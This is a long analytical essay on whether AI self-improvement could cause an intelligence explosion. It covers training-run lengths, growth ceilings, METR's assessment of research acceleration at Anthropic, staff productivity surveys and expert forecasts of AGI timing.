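Chan and colleagues list long training runs as an obstacle, and these would soon hold back the tenfold speed-up they calculate. In their calculation, the third doubling of efficiency takes 2.6 months and the ninth about two weeks, while a training run can take three months or more. If AI researchers improved only when a company trained a new model from scratch, the later doublings would arrive faster than the systems supposed to produce them.

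Epoch AI found in July 2025 that the training time of leading language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and expected it to stop growing at around nine months, probably in 2027. Beyond that length, a company does better to wait and start with newer methods and chips. A run that has to finish on a fixed date does work in proportion to its length *T*, but its methods and chips are *T* years out of date, so its value is proportional to *T* × e^(−*gT*), where *g* is their combined exponential rate of improvement. That is highest when *T* = 1/*g*. If algorithms improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, *g* is about 1.4 and the longest run worth doing takes 8.6 months, which matches Epoch AI's central estimate. Faster progress would push companies towards shorter runs. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, the longest run worth doing would take little more than a month.

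Companies can also use efficiency gains to train models faster. In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, Tom Davidson guesses that software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. By this estimate, retraining adds a sixth doubling, which the company uses to train an equally good model in half the time, so acceleration takes only about 20% longer.

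This assumes that training runs have already become shorter as AI gradually took over the research. If full automation arrives suddenly, the delay is much larger. In one version of Forethought's spreadsheet model, software reaches infinity in 5 months without retraining, in 10 months if training runs start at 30 days, and in 16 months if they start at 100 days. Software can't reach infinity if each generation takes some minimum time, so these figures are best read as rough times until some limit takes over.

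Shortening runs also uses up some of the limited efficiency gains available. Cutting a 90-day run to one day requires a 90-fold efficiency gain, or about 6.5 doublings. If only ten doublings are possible, about 3.5 remain for making better systems. Shortening runs this way also works only while a company can keep all its chips busy on each run, which at some point becomes impossible.

Some improvements, such as better prompts, better tools and more efficient inference, help at once and need no new training run. Developers can also improve an existing model repeatedly through post-training. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far these methods can go. Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of gains early, because each covers only a tiny part of what makes a good AI researcher. An agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffold will probably improve for a while and then stall unless its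 underlying model also improves.

The minimum time per round limits how many rounds fit in a year, so the speed-up depends on how much each round adds. Suppose efficiency triples every year at today's pace. To make ten years of progress in one year, each round would need to raise efficiency almost sixteenfold if rounds take three months, but only 2.5-fold if they take one month. Critics who point to slow training therefore have a good argument against a tenfold speed-up if rounds stay at three months and bring ordinary gains, but a much weaker one if companies shorten rounds to a few weeks.

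In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, the mathematician Mikhail Burtsev (2026) reaches a similar limit with a different model, in which each gain in AI capability speeds up research only after a delay. If each gain leads to a gain twice as large one cycle later, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find, a head start can at best double once per cycle, however much research effort a company adds. But a lot of progress can still happen within one cycle. With a six-month delay and very strong feedback, AI in his model goes from human level to far beyond it in just over five months, compared with 72 years without feedback. Burtsev chose these feedback strengths to show what the model can do, so the five months are not a forecast.

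### Ceilings and phases

Growth with a shortest round would still continue for ever in the equations, so something else has to stop it. Ord lists several ceilings:

- Intelligence itself has limits. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, could lose an unbalanced game, and could not predict every chaotic system.
- Resources are limited. The sun is one of about 200 billion stars in the galaxy, and expanding beyond it would be slow.
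- The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows.
- The best possible neural network may make far worse use of its compute than some other kind of system would.
- Even a very intelligent system may lack the data to learn some skills.
- The AI that starts the process may have flaws that stop it before any of these limits matters.

If an intelligence explosion could stop at any of the ceilings below the limits of intelligence itself, two explosions could end at very different levels, and either might produce something far from perfect. Discussions of an explosion often assume that it ends only at those limits, and so treat its product as nearly all-knowing.

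A limit on growth is hard to detect while it is still far off. In the standard equation for growth that levels off, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the limit already reached. At a tenth of the limit, the growth rate is only 10% lower than it would be with no limit, a difference that rough measurements of AI progress would easily miss.

Ord expects an explosion to happen in phases, because there is a shortest possible round and a ceiling on capability. In phase 0, before the explosion starts, people do the research and capability grows exponentially. In phase 1, AI takes over more of the work and rounds get shorter, so growth is faster than exponential. In phase 2, rounds can't get any shorter, and growth is exponential again but much faster than before. In phase 3, capability approaches the ceiling and levels off. This assumes each round improves capability by a constant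 percentage, and other patterns are possible.

In the example with a 3-month floor, phase 1 lasts 45 months. If the ceiling is about a thousandfold improvement, or ten doublings, phase 2 lasts 18 months, ignoring the slowdown just below the ceiling. It brings six doublings, which would have taken 12 years at the original pace.

That would still be an intelligence explosion as Chan and colleagues define it. A minimum time per round rules out only the singular kind. Models that predict singular growth within a set time, as Davidson, Halperin and colleagues' does within six years, at best give a date by which their equations must have stopped working. This does little to weaken the advocates' case, since Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects literal infinity. He adds that AI could be dangerous without changing the shape of the curve. If it made everything happen ten times as fast,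 each year would bring a decade of progress.

Ord nevertheless said in a July 2026 podcast interview with Rob Wiblin that self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, though he finds one credible and can't rule out that it happens within nine months. He thinks this largely depends on whether AI progress comes mostly from small improvements, which current systems may be able to make, or from rare creative ideas, which they haven't yet shown they can produce.

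Ord suggests that governments require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for training on problems with checkable answers. Falling generation times would be the clearest sign of phase 1. The evidence so far is less direct. According to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a METR study found that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, but sceptics replied that the company's spending on compute was growing even faster.

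## What do measurements inside AI companies show?

Until companies report their generation times, outsiders must rely mostly on cruder evidence of how much AI already helps the people who build it. METR has collected such evidence since 2025, and its first result was that AI slowed people down.

### From slowdown to speed-up

In a trial in the first half of 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers complete 246 real tasks from their own projects, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI tools on. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

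The models in that trial are long out of date. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes follow-up data suggesting that newer models speed developers up substantially. METR no longer relies on the method, however, because some developers who expected AI to make their work much faster refused to take part or held back particular tasks. The remaining tasks were probably the ones where AI helps least, so the true speed-up was likely larger than the measured one.

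Many developers now also run several agents at once, which makes it hard to time a single task. Suppose a task takes 90 minutes by hand and two hours with an agent, and the developer runs three such tasks at once. A trial that timed each task would show that AI makes it take a third longer, although the developer finishes all three in two hours instead of four and a half.

Developers in the 2025 trial thought they had saved time when they had lost it. The size of that error is the trial's most useful result today, because most of the later figures come from people judging their own speed.

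### What employees report

Cunningham and colleagues collect the main surveys. In a METR survey published in May 2026, technical workers estimated their gain from AI at 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic's staff reported a gain of about four times in April 2026, in the system card (a document on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview.

By October, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated in informal Slack polls that they were about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

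Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains what the fourfold figure would mean if taken literally. Anthropic would be equally happy to keep AI or to have its technical staff do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast without it. The author thinks a gain that large is very unlikely, and guesses that the true multiplier was about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone.

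METR is sceptical of such surveys too. METR (2026) reviewed a different staff survey, in Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, and concluded that the answers gave little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and the framing may have influenced the answers. METR's own research had also shown that people estimate their gains badly. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers the twelvefold figure very weak evidence, because staff answered with little effort and one person's gain is not the whole company's.

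A company's research can speed up much less than its staff do. Suppose that staff make up a third of research input and compute the rest, the weights Ho and Whitfill suggest, and that the elasticity of substitution between them is 1. If staff work four times as fast, total research effort rises only 1.6-fold. Even if the twelvefold answers were accurate and staff worked twelve times as fast, it would rise only 2.3-fold.

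The trend is more informative than any single figure. If staff exaggerate by about the same proportion each time, a rise from four to twelve still means their real gain has roughly tripled. But they may exaggerate more as the models become more impressive, and the polls can't rule that out.

### How much of the research does AI do?

Anthropic also reports that the number of lines of code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. The company warns in *When AI builds itself* that this almost certainly overstates the gain. AI makes it easy to write code that nobody would otherwise have bothered with, and adding more code does not necessarily mean making more progress.

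Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from about 1% in March. Chan and colleagues describe this as work that AI completed autonomously with only high-level human supervision. Naam, discussing Anthropic's published graph, says that AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of the tasks but completed none of them autonomously. The two descriptions are compatible if a person still supervised the work that Claude led.

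The 26% may be inaccurate because Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led the work, and a model may not judge its own contribution well. The share could also rise because AI does many extra jobs that people would have skipped, even if the essential ones get no faster.

Even if the figure is right, it implies only a modest speed-up by itself. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest went at the old pace, a project would take 74% as long, so research would go about 1.35 times as fast. A bigger gain would require AI to help people with the other 74%.

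In its report on research acceleration, which Naam discusses, OpenAI sorted internal research tasks by how long a person would need for them. Its models completed tasks of under 15 minutes without human intervention 86% of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of roughly 15 minutes, and they did no better in July than their average for the period.

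Time horizons estimated from benchmarks are much longer. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could complete 80% of coding tasks that take people three hours. Using Epoch AI's rule that five more ECI points roughly double the time horizon, Naam calculates 80% horizons of about 4 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 hours for its GPT-6 Astra. These are about 16 and 44 times as long as the 15 minutes inside OpenAI.

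Naam grants that the tasks differ, but thinks the gap is too big for that to explain. Either way, the gap is a good reason not to read a benchmark's time horizon as the length of research project that a company can hand over to a model. If success on each 15-minute step were independent, a model that succeeds 86% of the time would complete ten steps in a row only 22% of the time, and the 32 steps of an eight-hour day less than 1% of the time.

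But this figure can make AI look less useful than it is. Real agents notice some of their mistakes and try again, so failures don't multiply in this way. The figure also measures how independently AI works, not how much it speeds people up. A researcher who has to step in on one short task in seven may still get a lot more done. And the flat results in July may partly reflect staff giving newer models harder work of the same length.

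In other tests, AI does better at some parts of research than others. Cunningham and colleagues report that on optimisation problems, where the goal is to improve a number that a computer can check, recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours. The same models often fail on complex debugging problems. In Anthropic's tests of research decisions, Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. But Anthropic says Claude is still much worse than people at choosing goals. The test probably covers smaller choices within a project, not which project to start.

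Spending is another clue to how useful AI labour is, because companies presumably pay for it only if they think it helps. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, but it did not publish the share itself. A rise from 0.01% to 1% would hardly matter, while a rise from 0.3% to 30% would have transformed how the company does research.

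### Is one more point worth 15% more research?

Cunningham and colleagues use the available numbers to test whether the feedback loop can sustain itself. They measure AI capability with the ECI and ask how much one extra point has to raise a company's research effort. Their reasoning has three steps:

1. They take the returns to research, *r*, to be 1. So 15% more research effort eventually leaves algorithms about 15% more efficient than they would otherwise have been.
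2. In Epoch AI's data, multiplying training compute by about 2.7 goes with 6.5 more ECI points, so 15% more compute is worth about one point. They assume that 15% more efficient algorithms are worth the same.
3. So if one extra point raises research effort by 15%, that effort produces about one more point, which raises effort by another 15%, and so on.

The 15% is simply 1 divided by 6.5. If a point adds more than that to research effort, the acceleration is self-sustaining.

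To estimate the actual gain per point, Cunningham and colleagues start in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. The evidence at that time did not clearly show any gain from AI. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain. Each point was therefore worth about 9%, since 16 successive gains of 9% multiply to about four.

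At 9%, one extra point leads to about 0.56 of a point more, then about 0.32, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 points. This loop fails the test because it can't keep itself going. But it more than doubles the effect of any outside push, such as a new supply of chips, so a company could still gain a lot from it.

The fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say themselves. The table repeats their calculation with the smaller estimates.

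| Assumed gain over the 16 points | Gain in research effort per point | Further points from one extra point | How many times stronger the loop must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold (Anthropic staff) | 9% | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| 2-fold (top of METR's survey) | 4.4% | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| 1.55-fold (Redwood Research post) | 2.8% | 0.18 | 5.6 |
| 1.4-fold (bottom of METR's survey) | 2.1% | 0.14 | 7.3 |

In all of these rows, a gain in people's productivity counts as an equal gain in research effort. If staff make up only a third of research input, even the fourfold gain is worth just 2.9% per point, and the loop is about five times too weak.

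Other problems with the calculation make the loop look weaker than it is. The 9% is an average over a period that began with no clear gain, so the latest points were probably worth more than the early ones. Cunningham and colleagues similarly say that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

In Slack polls, Anthropic's staff reported that their gain doubled between Mythos 5 and the best internal model in October. That doubling meets the 15% test if the two models are less than about four and a half points apart. Anthropic has not published the gap, and the polls are poor evidence, but the example shows how a loop could fail the test on average and still pass it at the latest step.

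The value of *r* matters at least as much. At the highest estimate of efficiency growth, tenfold a year, *r* is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so a 9% gain would be enough. At the lowest estimate, 2.5-fold a year, the threshold is about 18%. They stress that their calibration is very rough and does not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

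In September 2026, the same month as Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, Naam published his estimate that the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak. The more cautious estimates of AI's help in the table easily lead to a shortfall of this size, so his conclusion doesn't depend on an unusual view of the data.

Naam distinguishes five types of recursive self-improvement. In the mildest, AI makes human researchers more productive. In the next three, AI becomes increasingly autonomous but still faces diminishing returns. In the last, its self-improvement runs away to superintelligence. He sees progress on the first two types and no clear evidence of the third, apart from recent claims by the Chinese company Alibaba. He expects autonomous self-improvement to arrive eventually, but doubts it would run away without a major conceptual breakthrough.

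Noahpinion argues that AI can automate only short pieces of research, that each gain in capability should speed up research less than the last, that further acceleration will need exponentially more compute and money, and that there is no sign yet that progress has sped up.

The OpenAI data support the first argument well, but short pieces of work may be enough for a large speed-up if people join them together. The second and third arguments are the familiar ones about diminishing returns and bottlenecks. Garicano and Imas's spending figures are consistent with both, but also with an *r* above 1.

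The fourth argument was already open to question when Naam made it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found in April 2026 that three of four measures of AI progress had sped up. Epoch AI links this to the arrival of reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. Companies were also using more compute for each answer and doing more reinforcement learning. Acceleration from a new method doesn't show that AI was improving itself, so Naam could accept it and still say that no feedback loop had appeared. Two months later, METR published evidence of such a loop.

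### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. Its staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on algorithmic efficiency and training compute, and spending on AI agents over time. They also held about 15 interviews with key employees.

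METR had not expected to find much acceleration. It thought that, given diminishing returns and the reliance on growing compute, a large acceleration would probably require other inputs to grow remarkably fast. After seeing the data, most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times, and the team still disagrees to some extent.

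The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, the AECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that training compute did not start to grow faster, so compute growth doesn't explain the speedup.

METR guesses that "perhaps ≈80%" of the current acceleration is due to AI. If so, AI adds about 0.7 of a year's progress to each year, and other causes add about 0.2. METR thinks those other causes probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Luisa Rodriguez writes that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but could not explain why it has lasted.

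Doubling the overall pace of progress requires more than doubling the pace of algorithmic progress if training compute keeps growing at the same rate. The company in the earlier example triples its algorithmic efficiency and quadruples its training compute each year, a 12-fold gain. At 1.9 times that pace, the yearly gain would be about 112-fold. If training compute still quadruples, efficiency has to rise about 28-fold. On these numbers, Anthropic would be making about three years of its former algorithmic progress in one year.

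That may be what happened, but the index may also have become easier to raise. Many of its tasks have answers that a computer can check, and companies now train their models heavily on such tasks. If a point on the AECI reflects a smaller gain in general ability than it did in 2024, algorithms did not have to improve as much to produce the same rise. METR names the focus on checkable tasks as one reason it might be overestimating the acceleration.

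uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* gives, in German, METR's reasons why its estimate might be too high or too low. It might be too high if METR gives too little weight to causes other than AI, or to reasons why Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It might be too low because some growth rates have risen further in recent months, because more automation could speed things up again, and because the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

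The biggest difficulty for outsiders is that they cannot see much of the evidence. METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public. It redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR says the public has to trust its judgement far more than would be ideal. Researchers at both organisations are also unsure how to fit the evidence together.

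Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

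There are some reasons to trust METR here. It accepts no payment from AI companies for its work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, although they give it access to their models. It also published a conclusion that was awkward for Anthropic. The company's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI helps it make two years of progress in one. Anthropic reported in August that it did not believe its models had reached this threshold, but METR judged that the public version of the report understated the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has now crossed the threshold, though she was not giving METR's official view.

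In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that none of this surprised him and that readers should have believed the companies' own statements earlier. But many forecasters expected the intelligence explosion sooner after reading METR's findings.

Critics can accept METR's findings without giving up their main claim. Anthropic used much more compute during the year, and it may have spent far more on running AI agents. Self-sustaining acceleration would require progress to keep speeding up without such growth in inputs. A company could double its pace once by buying a large amount of AI labour, then find that the next doubling needs a much larger purchase.

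METR's data are also consistent with Naam's view of how AI helps. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and that fully autonomous contributions are still small, though there are signs that they will soon matter more. Making two years of progress in one year also falls short of an intelligence explosion as Chan and colleagues define it.

But METR's findings weaken the argument that the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak. If AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7, staff surveys are no longer the only sign that it adds a lot to research. METR also saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experiments or data would stop further progress within 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so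 outsiders can't compare it with the estimates by Whitfill and Wu or by Gundlach and colleagues.

### Why the public index looks different

Someone who looks only at the public ECI could reasonably miss the acceleration that METR describes, partly because the index covers only released models. METR also saw three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. With released models alone, a critic can argue that Mythos Preview was a one-time jump in an otherwise unchanged trend. On Anthropic's index, Mythos Preview was almost six points above the old trend, while Claude Opus 4.7, which came out later, was within about a point of it. Including the newer internal models raises the estimated acceleration from 1.7 times, the figure in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, to METR's 1.9 times.

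The two indexes also contain different tests. Anthropic adds internal benchmarks to its version, and *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, suggests that these may push its scores above Epoch AI's. According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), Claude models have consistently scored higher on software tasks than their general ECI would predict, and lower on mathematics. An index with more software tests would therefore give Claude a higher score, and would rise faster if Anthropic was improving fastest at software.

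Progress on WeirdML, one of the four measures in Epoch AI's April study, had not sped up. WeirdML is a set of unusual machine-learning problems that allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies have not recently trained their models for such conditions. Progress can therefore speed up on the tasks that companies train their models for without speeding up on others.

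The baselines also differ. The public trend usually follows the best model from any company, while the AECI compares Anthropic with its own past. Suppose the best models had been improving by 14 points a year, and one company had been gaining only 10 but now gains 19. That company would be improving 1.9 times as fast as before, but only about 1.4 times as fast as the earlier industry trend. METR's caveat about Anthropic's slow early progress matters because some of the acceleration could be Anthropic catching up.

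Epoch AI's results from November 2026 are consistent with a modest acceleration but don't settle its size. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the ECI, five points above GPT-6 Astra and ahead of the earlier trend. Within a week, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched it. If Anthropic has a feedback loop that works twice as well as before, either OpenAI has one too or the advantage does not yet show in released models.

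The best public score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a five-point lead equals about four months of progress at that rate. Single releases have been that far ahead before, as Mythos Preview was on Anthropic's index. If the whole frontier were now moving 1.9 times as fast, it would gain about 27 points a year. After three months it would be only about three points above the old trend, which is less than the jump from one good model. After a year it would be about 13 points above, which would be hard to attribute to luck.

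## When could it happen, and is 150 years still in dispute?

METR's report on Anthropic led several forecasters to expect an intelligence explosion in 2027 or soon after. The timing claim that critics attacked in 2011 was much weaker, because it allowed any date up to late 2161. They also objected on more general grounds, doubting that anyone could forecast a technology that far ahead.

### Forecasts without milestones

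Shmi, a commenter on a page Luke Muehlhauser posted as lukeprog, called a prediction several decades ahead, with no clear milestones on the way, "equivalent to a wild guess". Shmi's example was a 1966 radio documentary about life in the year 2000, whose guests expected people to work a day or two a week and to control the weather. The psychologist Steven Pinker similarly argued that being able to picture a future is no evidence that it is likely or even possible, citing the domed cities, jet-pack commuting and nuclear-powered cars that futurists promised in his childhood.

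Muehlhauser replied to Pinker that science fiction becomes fact several times a year. Both were picking examples. Neither counted the hits and misses among all the forecasts from one period, which is needed to learn how often such forecasts come true. Pinker's jet-packs also failed because hardly anyone will pay to commute by one, even though engineers have built them. That reason barely applies here, since AI companies already spend heavily on using AI for research.

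Shmi's complaint about milestones was fairer, and another reader, magfrump, answered it by listing eleven. AI systems have since passed most of them. They answer questions in ordinary language and learn games by playing against themselves, as AlphaGo Zero did in 2017. The Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*, says that Claude Mythos has found previously unknown flaws in software, which goes beyond magfrump's "automated bug fixing". Robots are further behind. Clark doesn't expect two-legged robots to start doing useful work alongside tradespeople until April 2028. One milestone, emulating living animals starting with the worm *C. elegans*, turned out not to matter, because companies built today's AI without it.

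A reader called djcb proposed a harder test, software that discovers and proves interesting theorems, and pointed out that no program could prove Fermat's Last Theorem. In September 2026 dozens of Anthropic's AI agents, under one researcher, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of it in 11 days, but they were formalising a result that Andrew Wiles had proved in the 1990s. The Riemann hypothesis fits djcb's test better, because it had been open since 1859 when Claude and Levent Alpöge proved it in November 2026. Claude has since helped to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #196*.

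These milestones measure how capable AI is, not whether its progress speeds itself up, so a critic can accept all of them and still expect the returns to research to stay below 1. The milestones do refute two other comments from 2011. One reader saw almost no progress towards AI that works across many fields, and another thought the next 50 years of AI might look much like the last 50.

### How little a 150-year claim needs

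If an intelligence explosion has the same chance *p* of starting in any given year, the chance that it starts within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Chance per year | Within 10 years | Within 50 years | Within 150 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2% | 10% | 26% |
| 0.46% | 5% | 21% | 50% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 78% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | over 99.9% |

Someone who thinks an intelligence explosion has a 1% chance of happening each year can confidently reject forecasts that it will happen in the next decade, but should still agree with Muehlhauser that it is likely within 150 years. A yearly chance of less than 0.5% would make it as likely as not over that period. Fifteen of the 150 years have passed, which raises the required yearly chance only slightly, to about 0.5%.

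The calculation is crude because the real chance changes from year to year. It was practically zero when computers could not do research, and it should rise as they get better at it. A more serious problem is that an explosion may be impossible. If there is a 40% chance that diminishing returns or some other obstacle always prevents one, and a 1% yearly chance otherwise, the chance over 150 years is only 47%.

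So a critic rejecting the 150-year claim needs a lasting obstacle, because a 20-year delay beyond what AI developers expect is not enough. Perhaps an explosion is impossible, or humanity will destroy itself first, as Bell expected, or people will ban the research and keep the ban going for more than a century.

Muehlhauser soon made a narrower claim himself. In *Intelligence Explosion* (2012), he and Salamon argue that there is "a substantial chance" of human-level AI before 2100 and, if it arrives, "a good chance" that an explosion follows. Splitting the claim in two makes it easier to see which part a critic disputes. It also lowers the overall probability. If each chance were 60%, for example, the chance of both would be 36%.

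Most critics now argue about the next few years instead, because companies and governments are making decisions based on near dates, and because events soon prove such forecasts right or wrong. Some of these critics take the risks of AI very seriously. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, for example, put the chance that Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 would come true at around 6%. It gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but said a more precise one, with predictions for the steps in between, would have been better. Shmi made the same complaint about a much later date.

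### What experts expect

The largest survey of AI researchers dates from 2023, when Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. The respondents' combined forecast, assuming science continued undisrupted, gave unaided machines a 10% chance of outperforming people at every possible task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 50% date was 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before.

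The same researchers gave a 50% chance that all *occupations* would be fully automatable by 2116, 69 years later than their date for all tasks. The two dates should be close, since occupations consist of tasks. A forecast that shifts by decades with the wording of the question can't be very precise. Most respondents also saw at least a roughly even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of machines being able to do every task.

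Newer answers come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, industry leaders and superforecasters. Most of the superforecasters were among the most accurate 2% in a large forecasting tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026 to questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as a commercial system that does at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a 90th-percentile professional, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

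The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree that such a system exists before 2100. If that happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by the 80% gives rough overall chances of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The superforecasters' answers were similar, with a median year of 2047.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a post on a forum for effective altruists, criticises an earlier question for having panellists predict each other's answers, which isn't quite the same as predicting AI progress. The institute asked what share of the panel would pick slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of 2030, and reported the answers as probabilities. Someone certain that progress would be moderate, but expecting 30% of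 the panel to disagree, would answer 70%, and the institute would record a 70% probability of moderate progress. The AGI question has less of this problem because it asks only whether a majority will agree.

The panel also forecast the size of AI's impact by 2040, on a scale that puts electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Experts on average gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, so they see about a one-in-three chance that AI will matter at least as much as farming did. Among people who had also answered in summer 2025, the average forecast rose over nine months by 0.2 of a level for experts and 0.4 for superforecasters.

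None of these panel questions was about an acceleration of AI research. METR (2025) asked about one in a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveyed only 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters. They put the chance that AI progress would triple its pace by 2029 at 8% to 20%. Such a tripling, which would fit three years of progress into one, is about the mildest event anyone would call an intelligence explosion. A little over a year later, METR's range for Anthropic's speed-up already reached about threefold.

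### Laboratories and universities

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is the fullest record of what researchers think about the explosion itself. It reports interviews from August and September 2025 with 25 of the 182 researchers invited. Eleven were current or former staff of leading AI companies, nine were academics and five worked elsewhere. The paper defines an explosion as AI building more advanced AI, faster and better each time, until the process sustains itself and no longer needs people. This is stricter than Chan and colleagues' definition, which doesn't require the process to run without people.

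Only two of the 25 interviewees clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Nearly all were willing to discuss an explosion as the natural result of automating AI research, though they disagreed widely about when it would come and how fast it would be. Technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews. Limited compute was mentioned as a possible constraint in 11 interviews, and limited data in five.

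Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvement. Academics more often saw large obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. One PhD student doubted that current language models could produce ground-breaking ideas, partly because nobody can tell in advance which ideas will be ground-breaking.

Participants gave several unflattering explanations for the split. Company researchers said that they had watched one objection after another turn out false, and that academics rarely thought about the subject. One PhD student said that anyone who raises it at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Company researchers also said that firm believers often leave universities to join the companies. More sceptical participants pointed out that the companies need to impress investors. Any of these explanations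 could be true, so the split is weak evidence about who is right.

The sample is also small and far from random. Ten participants came through personal contacts and recommendations, and seven were chosen because they had published on subjects like recursive self-improvement. One author did the main analysis of the transcripts alone, using Claude to sort the answers into categories. Still, outright rejection was rare even among the academics, who mostly expected bigger obstacles but did not think the goal impossible.

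### Have experts been too slow?

Broad panels have usually underestimated AI progress on questions that have since been resolved. In late 2025, the panel's median expert predicted that the best score on a set of very hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The set had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five, so luck could account for part of the forecasting error. But the institute had earlier found that experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

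In the spring of 2026, the median expert expected AI to reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. If Naam's calculation from ECI scores is right, GPT-6 Astra already has an 80% time horizon of about 11 hours. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, was proved about 14 years before that deadline.

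This record is a reason to move the panel's dates earlier, but it doesn't show how much earlier. AI has improved fastest on work like benchmarks and mathematics, while the AGI question covers every mainly non-physical occupation. A forecaster could underestimate AI at programming and still be right about how long it will take to match a good lawyer or manager.

### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

Clark estimates about a 60% chance that AI systems will be able to design their own successors without human help by December 2028. That would start a loop in which AI systems develop better AI systems without people, but whether progress then sped up sharply would depend on the returns to research.

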